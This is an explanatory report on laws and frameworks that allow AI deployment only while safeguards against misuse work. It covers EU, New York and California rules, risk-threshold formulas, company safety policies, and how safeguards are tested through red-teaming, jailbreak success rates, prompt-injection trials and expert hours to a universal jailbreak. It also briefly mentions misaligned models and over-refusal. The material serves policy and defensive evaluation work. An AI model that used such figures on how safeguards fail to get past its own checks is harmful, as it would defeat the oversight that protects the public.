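# Conditioning legal permission to deploy AI on proof that safeguards work

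## What it means to permit a capability only while its safeguards work

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has barred companies from marketing an AI system that readily produces realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if the system lacks adequate safeguards against this. A system with the same ability remains legal if its safeguards reliably block this use. The rule comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. According to the regulation's preamble, companies may continue to develop the technical ability itself.

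A capability is something an AI model or system can do, such as produce realistic images of a person or find flaws in software. A safeguard is a measure that stops people from using a capability for harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, checking who holds an account, or monitoring use. A conditional permission is a legal rule under which a company may deploy a capability only while its safeguards meet a stated standard.

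Permitting a capability only while its safeguards work is stricter than permitting it only if they work at release, because the company must repair a safeguard that later fails or stop offering the capability. Users share ways to get around filters, so a safeguard that held on release day may fail months later. The EU rule includes this continuing duty, since a provider (the company that places a system on the market) also needs safeguards that "correct observed or reported misuse".

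### The five parts of such a rule

A conditional permission needs a capability that triggers it, a threshold, evidence, an assessor, and a consequence for failing.

A capability trigger is hard to write because regulators often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives this as the reason governments have used computing power instead. A model trained with more than a set number of operations, commonly 10^26, gets extra scrutiny regardless of what it can do.

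The threshold is the level of safeguard performance that permission depends on, written as a number or in words. Evidence is what the developer must produce, such as test results, to show that its safeguards meet the threshold. The assessor, who may be the developer itself, decides whether the evidence is good enough. Consequences range from an order to do more testing to a heavy fine. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that the maximum fine under the EU rule is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

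The table lists the five parts for the EU rule, New York's RAISE Act, and Belfield's proposed "release gate", in which a regulator would decide whether a company may release a model. The RAISE Act entry uses the version that the legislature passed in 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025).

| | EU rule on sexual deepfakes | RAISE bill as passed in 2025 | Belfield's release gate |
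|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Making realistic sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Any "frontier model": chiefly, one trained with over 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million | Potentially high-risk frontier models, picked out by training compute |
| Threshold | "Reasonable and adequate" safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output | No "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Model and safeguards together "acceptably safe and secure" |
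| Evidence | Safeguards in line with the state of the art that demonstrably work; no set test | A written safety protocol, and test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Independent evaluations and tests |
| Assessor | The provider first, enforcement authorities afterwards | The developer first, the attorney general afterwards | A regulator, before release |
| Consequence of failing | No lawful sale; a fine | No lawful deployment; up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones; court orders | More tests, more safeguards or further training before release |

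All three thresholds are set in words, not numbers, whereas China has put numerical pass marks into a standard for generative AI services. The RAISE bill defines "critical harm" as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through a model committing what would be a serious crime if a human did it. But it gives no number for what counts as an "unreasonable risk" of that harm.

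The EU threshold applies to the safeguards themselves, while the RAISE threshold applies to residual risk, the expected harm that remains once the safeguards are in place. A developer could therefore meet the RAISE threshold with strong safeguards or with a model too weak to do much damage. Only Belfield's gate requires an outsider's decision before release. Under the EU rule and the RAISE bill, a developer judges its own safeguards, releases the product, and may learn later that an authority disagrees.

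### Bans, capability licences, disclosure and liability

Under an outright ban, a developer cannot gain permission by proving that its safeguards work, because any product in the forbidden class is illegal. The EU rule includes a small ban of this kind. A system whose intended purpose is to produce the forbidden images cannot lawfully be sold, whatever filters it has.

Under a licence based on capability alone, a developer gets permission by proving, before release or even before training, that a model's capabilities fall below a set limit. If the model exceeds the limit, better filters around it do not change the decision. Real proposals seldom rest on capability alone. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill in the US Congress that would forbid deployment of a covered model unless the developer takes part in a government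 testing programme and hands over code, training data and model weights on request. The penalty is at least $1 million a day. As described, the bill makes deployment conditional on taking part in the tests, not on how well the safeguards perform in them.

A disclosure duty requires the developer to publish certain facts accurately, usually at release. A company with poor safeguards can comply by describing them honestly.

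Liability after harm requires no proof in advance. After someone is hurt, a court decides whether the developer's conduct caused the injury and fell short of reasonable care. The injured party usually bears the initial burden of proof, and causation is hard to prove when a third person misused the model. The 2025 RAISE bill proposed a demanding test for such cases. Harm by an intervening person would count against a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented the harm. Lawmakers later dropped the first two requirements, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

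Unlike all of these, a conditional permission requires the developer to show that the safeguards work, both at release and for as long as the product stays on the market. Some legislatures combine these designs. New York's current law, for example, leaves existing legal remedies in place, so a developer there that files every document on time can still be sued.

### From licensing proposals to disclosure laws

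Markus Anderljung and colleagues set out an early academic version of the idea in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They proposed safety standards for the most capable models. Developers would assess a model's dangerous capabilities and controllability before release, let outside experts check the work, and use the results to decide whether and how to deploy the model. The paper discussed several ways to enforce these standards, the most demanding of which was to require a licence to deploy, or perhaps to train, such models.

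Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) developed the licence as "approval regulation", the method American regulators use for drugs and aircraft, under which a product cannot be sold until a regulator explicitly approves it on the basis of experiments. Salvador put one approval gate before large training runs and a second before deployment. The main difficulties included specifying what must be shown about a model before it is ready for deployment, and running experiments reliable enough to show it. Belfield's release gate, proposed the following month, is similar. It explicitly requires the regulator to judge the model together with its "accompanying deployment mitigations", so permission to deploy a capability depends on its safeguards.

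In September 2024 Holden Karnofsky described a more modest version called "if-then commitments". If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and delays deployment or development until it does. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must first make sure that ordinary users cannot get that help from it. Several AI companies had already adopted voluntary safety frameworks of this kind, so a legislature that wanted to make permission conditional had a template.

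California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against critical harms, and would have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting among other things that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. Its successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has no such prohibition on release. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), written while SB 53 and New York's bill both awaited a governor's signature, lists this first among the differences between them, since New York's bill prohibited deploying models at "unreasonable risk".

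### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act now require

SB 53's core duties, as set out in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, fall mainly on "large frontier developers". These companies must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten topics, including how they define the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, apply mitigations, use third parties to test those mitigations, and review their adequacy when deciding whether to deploy. With each new model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their own internal use of their models, and they may not make materially false statements about any of this. The section does not set a level that the mitigations have to reach. In findings reproduced in the Emerging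 Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislators wrote that they meant to create more transparency, but that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care".

New York reached nearly the same result through a longer process. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with the legislature, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, gives both dates. The amendment repealed the 2025 text and replaced it. Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* prints the old version of the key section with an effective date of 19 March 2026, so the duty to have "appropriate safeguards" and the ban on deployment that posed an unreasonable risk were apparently law for eight days.

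Neither appears in the replacement, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's section almost word for word. One difference is that a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten topics, while a Californian one must describe how the developer "approaches" them. The maximum penalties also fell to a tenth of the 2025 figures. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

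Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state only if it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the oversight office's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact people, so a developer with no safeguards could complete it.

Neither law directly makes deployment depend on how well safeguards perform, but both can do so indirectly because they require large developers to follow their own frameworks. Suppose a company's framework says it will not release a model with a certain biological capability until outside testers have failed to get past its filters. If it releases the model anyway, New York's attorney general can seek a penalty. This amounts to a conditional permission, with a threshold set by the company. The company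 can also change its promise, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. And because a promise only to "consider" safeguards is hard to break, the arrangement gives developers a reason to be vague.

When Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire at New York's AI oversight office in September 2026, she said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

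### The argument over the design

Supporters of conditional permissions point out that most dangerous capabilities are also useful. Software that renders realistic human bodies, for example, lets clothes shops offer virtual try-ons and provides doctors with anatomical simulations, and the EU's lawmakers took care to keep both uses lawful. A ban on the capability would lose those uses, and a disclosure law would do little for people depicted in fake images. Tying permission to safeguards keeps the uses and gives developers a commercial reason to improve the safeguards, since a better filter can now gain them access to a market.

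Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, build this incentive into a scheme with three tiers of access. A system that has passed its tier's safety evaluations gets the broadest access the tier allows. One whose safeguards testers have removed gets the narrowest, or moves provisionally to the next tier up. They don't rely entirely on the incentive, though. Capability, autonomy and field of use determine the lowest tier a system can occupy, and good safeguards earn it broader access only within that tier. We can only guess for now how strongly developers would respond, because the EU rule has applied only since the start of December 2026.

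The main objection is that conditional permission requires someone to measure how often the safeguards fail, against what kind of attacker and after how much effort, with enough confidence to justify a market ban. The EU's lawmakers wrote that safeguards are adequate if they "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output, but gave no figure for "sufficiently". They had reason to know that technical standards can run late, because in the same regulation they attributed part of an unexpectedly heavy compliance burden to delays in preparing standards for high-risk AI systems.

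Governments' own capacity is also limited. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed 24 countries and found most of them weaker in technical evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment. The review used public documents up to August 2026 and covered what states have built, not whether a good test of safeguards is possible in principle.

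Much of the disagreement is about whether to require disclosure first or set standards now. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. On this view, disclosure produces the knowledge needed to set a sensible threshold. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) wants a federal law to give agencies the power to set standards now, including minimum safety measures, and to hold companies to them. The advocacy group would base those standards partly on practices that companies have already committed to, so that agencies could start before the science of measurement is finished.

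A legislature that adopts the rule without a good test of safeguards still has to decide who has the burden of proof. If developers have to prove that their safeguards work, and cannot, they can't release anything above the rule's capability threshold, and the rule works as a ban. If the regulator has to prove that the safeguards fail, and cannot, developers can release what they like, and the rule requires little more of them than a disclosure law would.

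## From a limit on harm to a required safeguard strength

The EU's lawmakers required safeguards to "sufficiently reduce" the forbidden output but gave no figure for how much is sufficient. A regulator who wanted a figure could choose how much harm to tolerate in a year, then estimate how much the capability would add if nothing stopped people from misusing it. From these two numbers, the regulator could work out the maximum safeguard failure rate, which is the largest share of harmful attempts that can get past the safeguards without the harm exceeding the limit.

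### The calculation

Suppose that N people a year try to cause a particular kind of harm, and that each success causes a loss L, in lives or money. A person succeeds with probability p0 without the AI's help and p1 with it. If the AI did not exist, the expected harm would be N × p0 × L a year. Once a company deploys the AI behind safeguards, a share s of the attempts get past them and succeed with probability p1. The rest go ahead without help and succeed with probability p0. Subtracting the first situation from the second leaves the harm that the AI adds:

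added expected harm = N × s × (p1 − p0) × L

If T is the most added harm that the regulator will tolerate, the safeguard failure rate has to satisfy:

s ≤ T ÷ (N × (p1 − p0) × L)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year attempt an attack, the AI raises each one's chance of success from 1% to 3%, and a successful attack kills 50 people. Without safeguards, the AI adds 20 successful attacks and 1,000 deaths a year. If the limit is one added death a year, s can be at most 0.001, meaning the safeguards may fail in at most one attempt out of 1,000. An attempt is one person's whole effort, so s has to account for people who try again after a refusal.

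One expected death a year would in practice mean an attack that kills 50 people about once every 50 years, so the limit is hard to check against experience. Even if the true risk were ten times the limit, the chance of seeing no attack in the first five years would be better than one in three.

A tenfold error in N changes the answer tenfold:

| Attempts a year (invented) | Highest tolerable failure rate | Added deaths a year if the failure rate is 0.001 |
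|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 10 |

A developer who planned for 1,000 attempts and faced 10,000 would therefore add ten deaths a year, even if its safeguards worked exactly as well as the regulator required. Errors in L and in p1 − p0 have the same effect, because the formula multiplies both by the number of attempts.

### Thresholds for risk, capability and safeguards

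If a model helps attackers so little that N × (p1 − p0) × L is below T, it needs no safeguards against that harm. The level of capability at which a model starts to need them is a capability threshold. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call T a risk threshold and recommend using it mainly to set capability thresholds.

In Koessler and colleagues' procedure, a company or regulator first sets the risk threshold. It then builds risk models, which trace the paths from a capability to a harm. It uses these risk models to find the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the threshold, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back below it. The company can then test each new AI model for the capability instead of estimating the risk again. The researchers prefer this because capability tests are much less uncertain than risk estimates.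 Until the estimates improve, they would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. For example, a company could keep a capability threshold that seems too lax according to the risk estimate if it had good reason to distrust that estimate.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, extends the scheme to safeguards. It pairs a "key risk indicator", such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill, with a "key control indicator", such as the number of jailbroken interactions a month. (A jailbreak is a request worded or disguised to get past the safeguards.) Once the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. Setting any two of the tolerable risk, the risk threshold and the control threshold determines the third. In the invented example, a limit of one death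 and a capability gain of 0.02 give a failure rate of 0.001.

Developers can also do the calculation in reverse, taking their safeguards as given and working out how far to limit the model's capability. Campos and colleagues think this is the usual case, because few safeguards work against the gravest risks. If the best available safeguards in the example failed in 1% of attempts, the developer could deploy only a model that raised attackers' chance of success by 0.2 percentage points or less. They propose that a developer that cannot reach the required control level should halt development until it can.

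Campos and colleagues give a fictional example about the theft of a model. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must maintain a specified level of computer security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. To find real numbers, they suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and revise them after seeing the group's answers. The experts might estimate which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large American company by ten percentage points. They concede that linking capabilities to risks this way remains difficult.

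### A safety case based on attackers' time

The formula treats each attempt as either blocked or helped. Real safeguards often only slow attackers down, so a fuller calculation has to include how long they will persist.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) built such a calculation for a hypothetical AI assistant in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model cannot give dangerous help, which amounts to showing that p1 − p0 is small. In a control case, the kind Clymer and colleagues wrote, the developer accepts that the model could give such help and argues that its safeguards prevent it from doing so.

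The developer starts with red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the safeguards fail. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to the harm, and each tester tries to get the model to fulfil them. The developer records how many requests each tester gets the model to fulfil over time. Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the work, so the system instead notifies them when it would have banned them and adds time to their recorded total. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts.

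The developer then estimates the risk with this expression:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts a year (N in the simpler formula), and D is the damage from each success (L in the simpler formula). p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on the attempt, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates R without the assistant and again with the assistant and its safeguards. The difference has to stay below the limit.

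Safeguards lower the risk by making attackers take longer to succeed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker needs 100 answers and would send an unprotected model five requests a day, finishing in 20 days. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success only after 80 days, and many attackers will have given up by then. If evading the safeguards takes more time than the model's help saves, the model is of no use to the attacker.

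Clymer and colleagues also address safeguards that fail after release. The developer they describe keeps red-teaming, lets the testers look for jailbreaks that other people have published or sold, and gives itself one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, they simulated a deployment in which someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because attackers needed time to use the jailbreak. A month would be too long for a harm that someone could cause in a few days. They leave such cases to future work.

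This is the most complete published method for getting from red-teaming results to a deployment decision, and it suits a conditional permission well because it covers the whole life of the product. But its most important steps still depend on judgement. The finished safety case relies on "expert assessment" as evidence that the requests are representative and that the estimates of attackers' numbers and persistence are cautious. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious values for the parameters.

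### The EU's acceptance criteria

The EU already requires something like this reasoning from developers that sign the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations.

A signatory defines tiers of risk for each serious harm it has identified. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can do now. The signatory describes the safeguards required at each tier and explains why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable. It may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and where necessary restrict, withdraw or recall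 it.

The company must also leave a safety margin to account for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to reveal everything a model can do, and users who get around the safeguards. In the invented example, a developer might aim for a tenth of the tolerable harm, which would lower the permitted failure rate from 0.001 to 0.0001. A tenfold underestimate of N would use up this entire margin.

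Each signatory reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The report includes estimates of the risk, a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. These are most of the inputs the calculation needs. But the code lets the company choose T, and it requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust" against jailbreaks and hostile retraining without setting a maximum failure rate.

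### What the companies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, pairs capability thresholds with safeguards. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", its earlier filters, along with access controls and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. An outsider could express this promise as a number only if they knew how often the earlier filters failed. The policy is more exact about capabilities. For instance, Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

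Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise, reasoning that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. Its policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the weapons threshold, the standard it recommends for the industry is a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it.

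The Centre for the Governance of AI, where Koessler and colleagues worked, reviewed the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The reviewers preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep, but feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They welcomed the regular risk reports that Anthropic now publishes, but noted that these still rest largely on the company's own account. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses words such as "low" and "very unlikely" to describe the risk in its headings on misalignment, meaning models that act on goals their developers did not intend.

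According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined, and met it in October 2026. A better search makes an estimate of s more credible, but it does not determine how low s has to be.

A company can also hold back a model without a numerical rule. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic had said in April that it could pause whenever it thought appropriate. This freedom lets the company act on dangers that its thresholds miss, but it does not help outsiders predict what the company will do.

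The fullest comparison of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which covers the 2025 versions. It found that OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept. OpenAI had therefore chosen an L for the formula but no T. Its safeguards had to resist jailbreaks, detect harmful use and limit some access to trusted users. Google DeepMind tied its capability thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but did not define the phrase. It listed safeguards that it "may" apply once a model crossed a misuse threshold.

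Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they took from the SaferAI scheme of risk and control indicators. A framework got 0% on a criterion that it did not mention and 100% for an exemplary treatment. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. Overall results ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%, Google DeepMind at 20% and a median of 18%. The criteria closest to the derivation produced these top scores:

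| What the framework should contain | Highest score | Companies with that score |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable risk as probability times severity | 10% | Meta, OpenAI, Magic |
| A threshold for misuse safeguards, in words | 75% | OpenAI |
| A threshold for misuse safeguards, in numbers | No more than 10% | None scored higher |
| Reasons why the paired thresholds keep risk tolerable | 50% | Google DeepMind |
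| Proof that misuse safeguards meet their threshold | 25% | Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |

Stelling and colleagues suggest, as an example, a rule that jailbreaks must succeed less than 1% of the time, but no company had a numerical rule of this kind.

An obvious weakness of the study is that SaferAI staff wrote it and scored the companies against SaferAI's own scheme. SaferAI had also helped to write one of the frameworks, that of the Emirati company G42. A company that rejects numerical thresholds on principle will score badly however good its safeguards are. The scores also measure only written promises, so a company with strong safeguards and a vague document would score worse than one with weak safeguards and a precise document. They also cover Anthropic's policy as it stood before the 2026 rewrite. But the finding that no company had published a numerical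 failure rate hardly depends on the scoring, and Anthropic's current wording for the weapons threshold doesn't include one either.

### How much the estimates can bear

Companies have a legitimate reason to avoid numbers. Nobody has a record of AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks from which to estimate N or p1, so estimates rest on models and expert opinion. If N, L and p1 − p0 in the example could each be ten times too high or too low, the tolerable failure rate could be anywhere from one in a million to 100% (no safeguards needed).

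A regulator can use a range for N instead of a single guess, but the range may make the rule stricter. Suppose N is equally likely to be 100 or 10,000. The limit applies to expected harm, so the calculation uses the average, 5,050, and the failure rate can be at most about 0.0002. That is about five times stricter than the result for a single guess of 1,000. The high estimates largely determine the average, and they often have the least evidence behind them.

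Capability thresholds avoid some of this, which is why Koessler and colleagues preferred them in 2024. That advantage has since shrunk in at least one area. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would like.

Whoever makes the estimates also has a lot of control over the result. A developer that halved its estimates of both N and p1 − p0 would quadruple its permitted failure rate, and an outsider would struggle to show that either change was unreasonable. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this. Fixing the threshold in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that a high risk is acceptable, but it gives the company a stronger motive to produce a low estimate.

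They suggest dividing the estimate among separate groups of experts, so that no group sees how its answer affects the decision. Each group could estimate the chance that an attacker succeeds at one step: planning, obtaining a pathogen, growing it, preparing it or releasing it. Regulators could also require outside assessors or make their own estimates. This would reduce the bias, though independent experts have no more past attacks to learn from than the company does. A wider safety margin would help compensate for the missing data, but it would also block more legitimate requests, a problem known as over-refusal. Clymer and colleagues warn that very cautious evaluations can end up "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

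Another reply is to compare a new model with those already on the market. This seems easier, since a developer can test two models side by side without knowing how many attackers there are. p0 then becomes the chance of success with the help of existing models. In the invented example, the AI raised the chance of success from 1% to 3%. If rival models already raise it to 2.8%, the new model adds only 0.2 percentage points, so the same limit on harm allows its safeguards to fail ten times as often.

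Koessler and colleagues think that added risk is usually the right measure where AI worsens an existing danger, but they note that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 frameworks that allowed comparisons with competitors. Anthropic's current policy still allows them, but if one plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and an independent trust must approve the risk report, and where the industry-wide risk is high, Anthropic must explain what it has done to alert the public. A regulator could avoid the problem more simply by fixing p0 at the level for a world without AI, or with the AI models of a stated year.

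### Who should set the limit

Better estimates would still leave open how much harm is tolerable. That is a political choice, and other industries have set very different limits. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits that range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere. Shipping regulators did try to weigh deaths against benefits, which they measured by company revenue. For AI, that measure would miss much of what the technology might contribute to science.

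Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set the limit, and Campos and colleagues agree, if the process is democratic. Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want companies to state their own limits after consulting the public. Stelling and colleagues found almost no sign that companies had sought outside advice on setting limits. Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate.

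The case for a public decision on T is strong, because most of the people who would die in such an attack have no say in what an AI company does. The case for having the government make all the estimates is weaker, because neither it nor the companies have all the information. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about would-be attackers. A sensible division would have the regulator set T and supply N, and the company supply p1 and s for others to check.

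The regulator would also have to say what the limit covers. American authorities used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, and later replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. An AI limit would also need to account for the number of models, because if it were one death a year for each model, 20 models could add 20 deaths a year while every developer complied.

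## How safeguard effectiveness is measured

A regulator who has worked out a tolerable failure rate, such as the one in 1,000 of the invented example, still has to find out whether a real safeguard meets it. There is no agreed way to do this, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Developers and government testers rely on four kinds of evidence, and each measures something different:

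| Evidence | Quantity measured | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed question sets | Failure rate: the share of harmful requests that get past the safeguards | How systems compare on the same known requests |
| Expert red-teaming with a time budget | Expert hours until the safeguards fail | How much work a skilled attacker would need |
| Public bounties | Successful attacks per tester or per thousand queries, at a stated reward | How the safeguards hold up against many people with different ideas |
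| Records of real use | Share of ordinary requests blocked; time taken to detect and repair a failure | What the safeguards cost legitimate users, and how fast the developer reacts |

### How many trials a failure rate needs

Suppose testers send n harmful requests and the safeguards stop every one. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because the testers may have missed the requests that would have worked. If each request independently gets through with probability q, the chance that the safeguards stop all n is (1 − q)^n. This chance is 5% when q is about 3/n and lower for any larger q, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. With 300 requests and no failures, the bound is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests with no failures.

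Attackers can also try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of k independent tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^k. If a filter stops 99.5% of requests, an attacker's chance of at least one success is about 5% in ten tries, 39% in 100, and 92% in 500.

The limit of one in 1,000 applied to all of a person's attempts combined. For an attacker who tries 500 times to stay below that limit, the safeguards could fail on only about two tries in a million. Testers would need about 1.5 million trials without a failure to show that.

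OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, gives results for repeated attempts at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The security company Gray Swan ran the tests using 1,810 attacks from its own collection. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own automated tests of the same kind of attack, Astra resisted 99.79% of the time. At that 0.21% failure rate, 15 independent attempts would have only about a 3% chance of at least one success, so repetition explains just part of the gap between 0.21% and 8.5%. The rest presumably comes from differences between the attacks.

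Both formulas assume that trials are independent, which is rarely true in practice. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested Anthropic's filters on 5,681 jailbreak attempts, but all of them used the same ten questions about chemical weapons, so the results provide little evidence of how the filters would handle other questions.

The same average failure rate can also result from very different patterns of failure. A rate of 0.5% might mean that every request has a one-in-200 chance of getting through, or that one request in 200 always gets through and the others never do. In the second case, an attacker who finds the weak spot can use it as often as they like and share it with others.

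### Why fixed tests overstate safety

Fixed question sets are cheap to run, and anyone who has the questions can repeat the test, which helps explain why China built its standard for generative AI services around question banks. But the questions stay the same, while attackers learn from each refusal and try something else. Attackers also need only one approach that works, and they can look for it wherever the safeguards are weakest. Developers can train their safeguards on known attacks, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with the test.

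The choice of test prompts can also favour the newest model. For one fixed test of Astra, OpenAI used prompts that attacker programs had written to break earlier GPT models. The earlier models scored worse, as OpenAI had expected, because the prompts targeted their weaknesses. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker program it had not used to produce training data, which reduced any advantage Astra had from training on similar prompts. But the test does not measure how well Astra would resist later attackers, who would study Astra itself.

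OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of progress on those requests, but the figure covers only the model's own refusals. The complete product should do better because it adds filters and account checks, though it could do worse against people who study it for weeks.

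OpenAI also ran a harder test in which attacker programs read the model's answers and adjusted their approach over several turns. The model passed only if it gave no harmful help in any of the n attempts allowed. Such a test produces a curve showing the model's chance of passing for each number of attempts. This is much more useful to a regulator than a single percentage, because the regulator can look up the result for the kind of attacker it is worried about.

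### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, often measures how long its experts take to break a system's safeguards. The experts look for a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that works across a range of harmful requests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

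UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Under a rule that safeguards pass only if experts can't break them, all of those systems would have failed, including the one that took 40 times as much work to break. The number of hours experts need to break the safeguards can also be a direct input to Clymer and colleagues' calculation of risk.

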